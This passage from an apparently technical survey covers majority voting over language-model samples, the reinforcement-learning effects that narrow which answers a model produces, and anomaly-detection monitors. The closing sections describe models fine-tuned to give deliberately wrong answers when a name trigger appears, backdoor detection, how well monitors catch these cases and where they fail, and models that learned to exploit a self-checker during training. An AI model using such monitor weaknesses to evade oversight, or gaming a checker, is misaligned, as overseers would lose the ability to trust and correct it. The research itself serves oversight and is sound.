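Voting thus lowered accuracy on most questions but raised it overall. If a model gives the correct answer 10 percent of the time and a wrong answer wins the vote, accuracy on that question falls by about 10 points. If the correct answer wins with 40 percent of the samples, accuracy rises by about 60 points. The largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

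The backfire rates mostly reflect how hard the questions were for these models. Qwen's vote was wrong about 63 percent of the time. When the vote is wrong, voting nearly always lowers accuracy unless the model never gives the correct answer, so a backfire rate of 56.6 percent is roughly what one would expect. Llama's accuracy was also barely above the 25 percent that guessing would achieve. A more accurate model would have a lower backfire rate even if voting worked the same way.

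### Three signals that failed to identify bad votes

Voting would be safer if a program could tell when to distrust the result. Bahuguna tested three possible signals.

Agreement, the share of samples that give the winning answer, was a poor predictor of whether that answer was correct. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the winner was correct 52.5 percent of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6 percent, slightly lower than when its samples were more divided. A rule that accepted the winner of eight samples if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a vote over 64, had almost the same accuracy as always using 64. The rule had little chance of doing better because it always relies on a vote, and when the model's most common answer is wrong, that answer usually wins with either number of samples. Bahuguna considers the weak link between agreement and correctness unexplained.

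The average entropy over all the tokens in a solution mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Qwen's solutions were about 600 tokens long, and only one token gave the answer. Including that token changed the average from 0.2237 to 0.2232 nats, so uncertainty about the answer had almost no effect on it.

The probability of the answer token avoids that problem, but Bahuguna found that the model assigned nearly all the probability to whichever answer it gave. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter had a median advantage of at least 20.4 nats over the next option, or odds of more than 700 million to one. The model's reasoning has probably already determined the answer by the time it writes the letter. Correct samples were slightly more likely to have a large advantage across different questions, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same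 question, so the advantage could not be used to choose between two competing answers. This last test used only Qwen.

With few samples, a vote can also fail through bad luck. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five-sample votes with greedy decoding on maths problems, using models of at most 1 billion parameters. Voting turned correct answers into wrong ones on 3 to 10.5 percent of problems and corrected wrong answers on 4 to 12.5 percent. It improved accuracy in seven of eight tests and lowered it by 3 points in the other. In 80 to 90 percent of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Two votes out of five are weak evidence that an answer is the model's most probable one, let alone that it is correct.

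### Where the agreement on wrong answers comes from

If most samples give the same wrong answer, the model may simply prefer that answer on that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. They used Ding's data, in which 53 participants in a graduate course collected batches of 50 samples from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, with several batches for most questions. Their method has four steps:

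1. Take a batch in which a wrong answer won the vote.
2. Use the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many votes by drawing independent samples with those probabilities, and keep the votes that a wrong answer wins.
4. Divide the winner's average share of the votes in the simulation by its average share in the real batches.

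The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59 to 78 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A simulation that spread the wrong votes evenly over the wrong answers reproduced only 34 to 55 percent across the two benchmarks. For five open-weight models, including versions of Qwen and Gemma, a stable preference on each question explained essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

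The difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may come from how the samples were collected. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, and a change of prompt could change which wrong answer the model tended to give. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let that tendency vary between batches, their simulation produced more agreement than they had observed on AIME. The open models always received the same kind of prompt, so the data cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

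These results show that independent samples can agree strongly on a wrong answer, so drawing more samples with the same prompt will repeat the mistake. The danger is greater when developers reward a model during training for matching the majority answer, because the model can then learn to repeat the mistake. The analysis does not explain why a model produces a particular wrong answer most often.

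### Whether stronger models have the same problem

Stronger models make fewer errors, but their samples still agree on many of them. In 77 percent of Ding's results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those results. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, although its samples agreed less often. Agreement was still a weak positive sign of correctness for every model and benchmark.

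Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models on 48 questions. When agreement among samples was high, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions may also come from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same under every ordering on only 56 percent of questions.

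Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question, for example by rewording it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were. About 90 percent of all answers were highly consistent, and 94 percent of those were correct, compared with 66 percent of the less consistent ones. Consistency was therefore a useful sign of correctness, but a filter based on it would have missed most of the errors, because 60 percent of the wrong answers were also highly consistent. The study compared versions of a question rather than repeated samples, so it bears on voting only indirectly.

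*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) provides a more controlled comparison, because Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning using the same parameters. Althoubi tested two model sizes on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning increased this probability in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

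Reasoning also made the model right more often, which left fewer problems for a vote to get wrong. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 47.0 to 33.9 percent on GPQA, and from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average across all ten comparisons. The two effects roughly cancelled, and voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on the main maths benchmark with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident samples, but in 280 tests across eight models this never produced a statistically significant improvement over a plain vote.

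Errors also recur in more practical tasks. *MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage applications, with two versions of the documents for each task. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to make an error on one version when it had made an error on the other. *MortarBench* attributes most errors to false beliefs rather than random variation, but the ratio doesn't prove this, because random errors would also cluster if some tasks were much harder than others.

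Voting may therefore help newer models less. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) finds that the gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. Agreement can still help a system decide when to answer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), voting over three runs of an agent improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left around 40 percent of the questions unanswered. On 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks, the agents were consistently wrong, and checking for agreement could not catch those errors.

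### Training a model to combine solutions

Majority voting uses only the final answer of each solution. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model called AggLM to read the solutions and write a new one. For each problem, Qwen3-1.7B produces eight solutions. AggLM, which starts as a copy of that model, receives the problem and all eight. The prompt includes a warning that any, all or none of them may be correct, and instructions to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. During training, AggLM gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

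The choice of training examples strongly affected accuracy. In most sets of eight solutions the majority was already right, so a model could do well by copying it. Zhao and colleagues kept all the sets with a wrong majority and added half as many with a correct one. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 63.6 percent without this training and 70.7 percent after training on this mixture. It scored 64.2 percent when trained only on sets with a wrong majority, and 66.2 percent when trained on all the sets.

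The table shows accuracy on AIME and on HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. Each competition has 30 problems, and the researchers averaged accuracy over many sets of samples.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| AggLM | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
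| At least one of eight correct | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AggLM also beat voting when it combined solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, though by only about 1 point on the two AIME tests. Its advantage was greatest when the leading answer had few votes, and it did about as well as voting when most solutions agreed.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how often AggLM recovers a correct answer that the majority outvoted. The table gives a rough idea, since AggLM closed between 27 and 57 percent of the gap between the accuracy of majority voting and the share of problems with at least one correct solution. These percentages are not exact recovery rates, because AggLM can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one or find an answer that none of the eight solutions contained. In one example, it found the correct area of a triangle although all eight solutions were wrong.

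Papers on other methods do report recovery rates, meaning how often the method picks a correct answer that was outvoted. *PoTRE* (2026) asks a model to choose among the answers of four agents, and reports a recovery rate of 22 to 41 percent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a system that examines the points where lines of reasoning diverge. It recovered 65 percent of outvoted correct answers on GSM8K and 82 percent on problems from AMC, a maths competition. When the majority was right, it kept the correct answer 97 and 92 percent of the time, respectively. Correct majorities are usually much more common than correct minorities, so overturning even a small share of them can cancel many recoveries.

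### Rules for overturning a majority

Overturning a vote helps only when the minority is more likely to be right than the majority. He et al. had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions and then vote. The models split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5 percent). Always siding with the minority would therefore do much more harm than good.

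Minority Sentinel, a system by He and colleagues, uses a classifier rather than a language model to estimate the probability that the minority in a debate is right. The classifier looks at 22 features of the debate, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The system overturns the vote if the probability is above a threshold. The minority was right in 81.2 percent of the overturned votes, and accuracy improved on all six datasets. The researchers chose each dataset's threshold to maximise the improvement, which probably makes the results look better than they would be on new questions. A language model that judged the same debates sided with more correct minorities, but it overturned so many correct majorities that overall accuracy fell.

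Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, propose a rule that, unlike Minority Sentinel, does not need training on questions with known answers. They divide 128 samples into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose samples agree keeps most of its vote, while a divided group passes much of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups keep or pass on the votes they receive in the same way, until every vote counts toward an answer. A wrong majority answer can then lose if its groups are internally divided and the groups voting for the correct minority answer agree more.

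With Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the rule raised accuracy from 40.7 to 42.2 percent. It corrected the vote on 366 questions and made it wrong on 185. At least one group had the correct answer on 44.7 percent of questions, so the rule closed a little over a third of the gap between 40.7 and 44.7 percent.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy developed another method that lets a minority answer win in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if it is not the most common.

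In one of their examples, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and predict on average that 80 percent will say yes. The other 35 know the right answer but realise that it is not widely known, so they predict that 70 percent will say yes. The average prediction across all 100 people is 76.5 percent for yes and 23.5 percent for no. Because 35 percent actually say no, "no" is surprisingly popular and is selected as the answer.

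The rule works because people who know the less obvious fact can often also predict the common mistake. It is less clearly useful for repeated samples from one model. These all come from the same parameters, so a sample with the correct answer may not contain any extra knowledge about why the others went wrong. A panel of different models is closer to the original setting, but shared misconceptions could distort both their answers and their predictions.

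### Checking an answer instead of counting votes

A program that can reliably check answers can replace the vote by testing each sample and returning the first that passes, so the success rate is pass@k. In the case where one wrong answer has 45 percent of the probability, a vote over many samples almost always fails, but checking ten samples succeeds 97 percent of the time. Even if only one sample in a thousand were correct, checking 5,000 would succeed more than 99 percent of the time.

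The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Fable, shows how much a check can change. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first. The counterexample showed that this is false in three or more dimensions.

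Checking a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture only requires calculating the determinant and finding two different inputs that give the same output, since no function can then recover the input. Neither step depends on how many other attempts reached the same conclusion. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), described the example as extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. So even when answers are easy to check, the model must still give the correct one enough probability for it to appear among the samples.

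Many questions have no such check, and an unreliable check can do worse than a vote. Zhao and colleagues used a reward model with 72 billion parameters to choose the best of eight solutions to the 2024 AIME problems. Its choices were correct 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for majority voting. When the solutions came from Qwen3-1.7B without its long reasoning, the reward model did better than voting, at 26.3 percent compared with 18.1 percent.

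## Reinforcement learning and rare correct answers

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model samples a correct answer. In maths, programming and formal proof, developers can reward every answer that passes a check. A rare correct answer then receives the same reward as a common one, but training may still favour the common one.

### How GRPO updates a model

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. It has three steps for each problem:

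1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the group average and lowers the probability of the rest.

The strength of the push on answer i is called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

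If one answer in a group of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. A clipping rule also stops training from raising an answer's probability further once that probability has grown by a set proportion, such as 20 percent.

### Rank bias

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found that GRPO favoured likely answers, even though its formula for the advantage does not depend on how likely an answer was. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, using 9,600 theorems and 32 attempts at each. Training clearly improved the success rate on 200 held-out theorems when the model had up to 16 attempts at each. The benefit shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the original model did better with the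 largest numbers of attempts.

The researchers then examined proofs for the first 800 training problems. They ranked each problem's proofs by their probability under the original model and checked which of the correct ones had become more probable after training. They found what they call rank bias, in which training was more likely to raise the probability of a correct proof that was already probable and almost never raised that of the rarest correct proofs.

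They attribute it to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, rather than to GRPO's objective. The objective gives equal credit for equal proportional increases, and doubling a tiny probability takes very little probability away from other answers. Their evidence is indirect. When they took two or three optimisation steps on each batch instead of one, rare proofs gained more. The first step probably pushed the likely proofs to the clipping limit, so the later steps acted on the others.

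A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose answers A and B are correct and have probabilities of 60 and 5 percent, and answer C is wrong and has 35 percent. The model stores one adjustable number per answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with the standard softmax function. One step of gradient ascent on the average reward changes each answer's number in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

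A's number therefore rises 12 times as much as B's. Because the probabilities must add up to one, B becomes slightly less likely even though it is correct. The training updates favour A even though the objective does not, since any mixture of A and B would receive full reward. A real language model shares its parameters between answers, so its behaviour is less predictable.

### A bonus for unlikely proofs

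To counteract rank bias, He, Fried and Welleck changed the reward to

r = R · (1 − β_rank · (G − rank) / G)

where R is 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, G is the size of the group, and β_rank is 0.25. Ranks run from 0 for the most likely proof to G − 1 for the least likely. For a group of four, the multipliers are 0.75, 0.8125, 0.875 and 0.9375. The table shows the effect when all but the third proof are correct.

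| Rank | Correct? | New reward | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most likely) | Yes | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.8125 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 2 | No | 0 | −1.73 | −1.70 |
| 3 (least likely) | Yes | 0.9375 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The rarest correct proof is now reinforced 2.5 times as strongly as the most likely correct one. Wrong proofs still receive no reward, however unusual they are.

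This "unlikeliness reward" substantially improved pass@k at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The original model would have solved 7,707 of the 9,600 problems during training. The model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the one trained with the new reward and two optimisation steps per batch solved 8,065. The researchers had also strengthened the KL penalty. That change alone stopped pass@k from falling but did not improve it much.

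The bonus adds almost no computation, while a second optimisation step lengthened each training round from about 190 to 260 seconds. The bonus may favour longer proofs, because the ranking uses the probability of the whole proof and each extra token lowers it. Nearly all the proofs in the experiment were under 512 tokens, so the results may differ for models that reason at length.

### Why pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

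If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training makes an easier problem more reliable but a harder one less likely to be solved:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the easier problem | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of solving the harder problem | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 15.5% | 30.1% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

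Pass@1 nearly doubles because the gain on the easier problem is much larger, in absolute terms, than the loss on the harder one. With 256 attempts, the easier problem was already almost certain to be solved, so only the loss on the harder one noticeably changes pass@256.

In practice the two curves may not cross until k is large. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) measured them on 120 problems from AIME, a maths competition.

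| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after GRPO | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after GRPO | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is weak evidence by itself, since a single problem in a set of 30 would account for it.

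Training for too long may cause much of the loss. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), continuing training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. With 8 or 16 samples per problem, a model trained with GRPO learns mostly from problems it would almost certainly solve in 256 attempts. Further training on these problems cannot add much to pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied.

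### Does training only sharpen the base model?

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's distribution, making it more reliable at problems it could already solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025) for this view, along with other studies from that year that found long training could produce new abilities.

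The zero advantage of all-wrong groups supports the sharpening view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. When each of three rounds of training began with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher's solutions evidently helped the models reach answers that they had not found by sampling.

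Abdulsalam and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model new ways to solve problems. They trained a small Transformer from scratch to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, so they knew exactly which steps it had seen. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step.

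The same thing happened when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 hard circuits within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. It also used a shortcut it had never needed in training, applying it correctly in seven of nine cases. The experiments show that training can produce new methods. But these problems were hard because the step-by-step solution exceeded a length limit, so the original models might have solved many of them if they had been allowed to write more.

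Whether reinforcement learning produces new abilities may depend on whether the model already has the basic skills they require. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine basic skills they already had. When models lacked those skills, the starting model caught up with the trained one within 32 attempts.

Tasks that require tools could also give reinforcement learning more room to produce new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model on 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. After training, the model could solve five questions that it had failed in 64 attempts before, and could no longer solve one that it had solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22 percent of the time, so the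 result is only suggestive.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements multiply over a long solution. If a problem takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds less than once in a million attempts. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds 13 percent of the time. Training that only sharpens skills the model already had can therefore make solvable a problem that was unsolvable in practice.

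Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested sharpening by sampling from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which favours likely answers in the same way as the exponent γ in the typicality-bias formula. This did not consistently improve results on AIME, but the test was not entirely fair because the sampling method also left more answers unfinished. They then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. For Qwen3-4B, this recovered 90.5 percent of the gain in pass@1 and reached a pass@256 of 67.5 percent, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. The useful changes from training can therefore be kept without the full loss of variety, although this method requires running both models for every token.

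### Other ways to preserve rare answers

Another option is to train the model mainly by penalising wrong answers. In the three-answer example, reducing C's probability to zero would divide its 35 percent between A and B in proportion to their probabilities, leaving them with 92 and 8 percent. B becomes more likely instead of less, but A remains 12 times as likely as B. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found that penalising wrong answers alone improved pass@k at every k, while rewarding only correct ones reduced diversity.

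CoRPO applies this idea to graded rewards. With ordinary GRPO, a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if it scores above the average of a bad group. CoRPO prevents this by replacing the group average with a minimum standard of correctness whenever the average falls below it. In tests with Qwen3-8B, models trained on maths with CoRPO did better at coding than those trained with GRPO, and models trained on coding did better at maths. CoRPO may learn more slowly on the training task itself, where GRPO can still do better. Developers also have to choose the standard.

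A more direct approach is to train for pass@k. If p is the model's probability of solving a problem, the pass@k gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which gives much more weight to problems the model rarely solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead maximises the logarithm of p, which corresponds to a mixture of the pass@k objectives over all k and multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1/p.

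| Chance of solving the problem | Weight for pass@1 | Weight for pass@8 | Weight for log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

Training for pass@8 thus gives almost no weight to problems that the model usually solves. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that this can lower pass@1 when the changes that help on hard problems hurt on easy ones. The log p objective keeps some weight on easy problems. In the experiments, it beat a pass@k method at every k tested, including k = 16 when that method was trained specifically for pass@16.

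Developers can also start with a more varied model. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on several different correct solutions to each problem, and these models kept producing varied answers during reinforcement learning. This method requires solutions from several teacher models. Stopping reinforcement learning earlier, before pass@k starts to fall, takes fewer resources but leaves rank bias in place.

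### When the majority answer is the reward

Without an answer key, some methods reward typicality itself. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. If training ran to its optimum in each round, the majority answer's probability p would become

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. In the previous section's example of concentrated errors, the correct answer had a probability of 30 percent and one wrong answer had 45 percent. With β = 1, and each round's model serving as the next round's reference, the probabilities change as follows.

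| Rounds of training | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Ten samples include a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 30% | 97% |
| 1 | 69% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 86% | 8% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 3% | 27% |

Real training takes smaller steps, but *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 as long as that answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability. When the majority answer is wrong, this training can remove the correct answer from the model's samples almost entirely, whereas a vote alone leaves it available for a later check.

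The method works well when the model's majority answers are mostly right. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested it on four maths benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 19.3 to 57.6 percent for Qwen3-4B, from 36.3 to 42.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.3 to 24.1 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

These averages hid losses on individual problems. In an analysis of three models and two benchmarks, 21.6 percent of problems got worse and only 0.7 percent counted as newly learned. The models improved mostly by becoming more reliable on problems they could already solve. The weakest model, Llama, got worse on 53.8 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, although its overall accuracy on them rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. The share for Qwen3-4B was only 0.8 percent. On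 the problems where Llama finished with a wrong answer or a worse result, the correct answer had won about 58 percent of votes early in training but almost none by the final third. Some decline was inevitable, because the researchers selected these problems for their poor final results.

He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding majority answers at first matched or beat training with an answer key. Accuracy later fell while agreement kept rising, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In 600-step runs, training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test with 32 problems, almost every majority answer was wrong and the model still improved on other problems, so an early gain in accuracy is not good evidence that the majority answers were right.

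Wrong labels can also do less damage than expected, an effect that *TRUER* (2026) calls a "lucky hit". Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 15 percent, the correct answer gets 10 percent, and other wrong answers share the remaining 75 percent. Three-quarters of the answers then correctly receive no reward, although training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer that won.

Rewarding the model's own confidence can fail in other ways. He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token led to repetition, much as beam search did with GPT-2. When they used a confidence reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

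To protect against wrong majorities, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make training more cautious when the vote is divided. This reduces the damage from unlucky samples, but it cannot identify a wrong answer on which most samples agree. Lin and colleagues use smaller rewards when the majority is unstable, give a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes while the majority is still changing, and skip some updates once a disputed answer has become dominant. Together, these measures cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. The method can also reward wrong minority answers, because it cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

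A check that does not depend on agreement can provide that information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues had models check their own solutions to a number puzzle, where finding the right expression is hard but checking it takes only simple arithmetic. Early in training, the models learned to exploit the checker and their judgements became less accurate, but this accuracy later partly recovered. Accuracy on the puzzles rose well above the level reached with a confidence reward.

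## Monitors that flag unusual behaviour

A program can test whether a proof or a piece of code works, but no such test exists for most of what a deployed model does with a user's files or email. Developers could train a monitor on examples of harmful behaviour, but they may have none for harms that have never happened or that nobody noticed. An anomaly detector doesn't need these examples, because it learns only from normal cases and flags whatever differs from them. It treats rarity as a sign of danger, much as a perplexity filter treats it as a sign of bad writing.

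### Measuring distance from normal cases

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual activity inside a model. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. If the model reaches an answer in an unusual way, its activations may be unusual even when the answer looks fine. This means supervisors don't have to guess in advance what might trigger bad behaviour.

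Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test this idea. They fine-tuned each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the model with "Bob" in the prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Their detector works in four steps:

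1. Collect trusted cases. These were Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, which represent the questions that people can check.
2. Turn each case into a list of numbers, x. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that estimate from one layer's activations whether a statement is true, and combined the outputs from all the layers.
3. Fit a Gaussian, or bell curve in several dimensions, to these lists. It has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
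4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of each new case, and flag the case if the distance is above a threshold:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single number, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several numbers, it also takes their correlations into account. Suppose two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more unusual because the two numbers normally rise and fall together.

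The Mahalanobis distance d(x) is another form of log-likelihood, with the fitted Gaussian as the reference model. Under that Gaussian, ln p(x) equals −d(x)²/2 minus a constant, so the cases with the largest distances are the least probable.

Mallen and colleagues scored their detector by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's, although it was built without any of Bob's cases. Unlike AUROC, a working monitor requires a threshold. Mallen and colleagues point out that choosing one may be difficult when the trusted cases are all easy, because truthful answers to hard questions may also look unusual.

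### Mixed results on quirky models

In April 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a harder version of this test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They suspected that the earlier detectors worked partly by recognising the name "Alice", so they used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that did not appear in the trusted cases. This made detection harder on most tasks.

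The detectors used many kinds of internal features and scoring rules, and were tested on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their average AUROC for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors separated the cases perfectly on several arithmetic tasks, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. On some tasks Llama had never learned to behave differently for Bob, so there was little to detect, though it had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when stakes are low but need to improve before people rely on them when stakes are high.

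The detectors also flagged cases where Bob's faulty rule happened to give the right answer. With Mistral and the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.83 for these cases and 0.79 for cases where Bob's answer was wrong. This helps a supervisor who wants to know when a model is using a different method, but a supervisor who only wants to find wrong answers would get false alarms.

A more recent method measures how well trusted examples explain a model's output and flags outputs that they explain poorly. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) used it on image models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It scored 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Preliminary results suggest that it also detects inputs unlike the training data, which could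 cause false alarms because such inputs can be harmless.

### Monitoring what agents do

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. A monitor can read a recorded list of the agent's actions without access to the model's activations.

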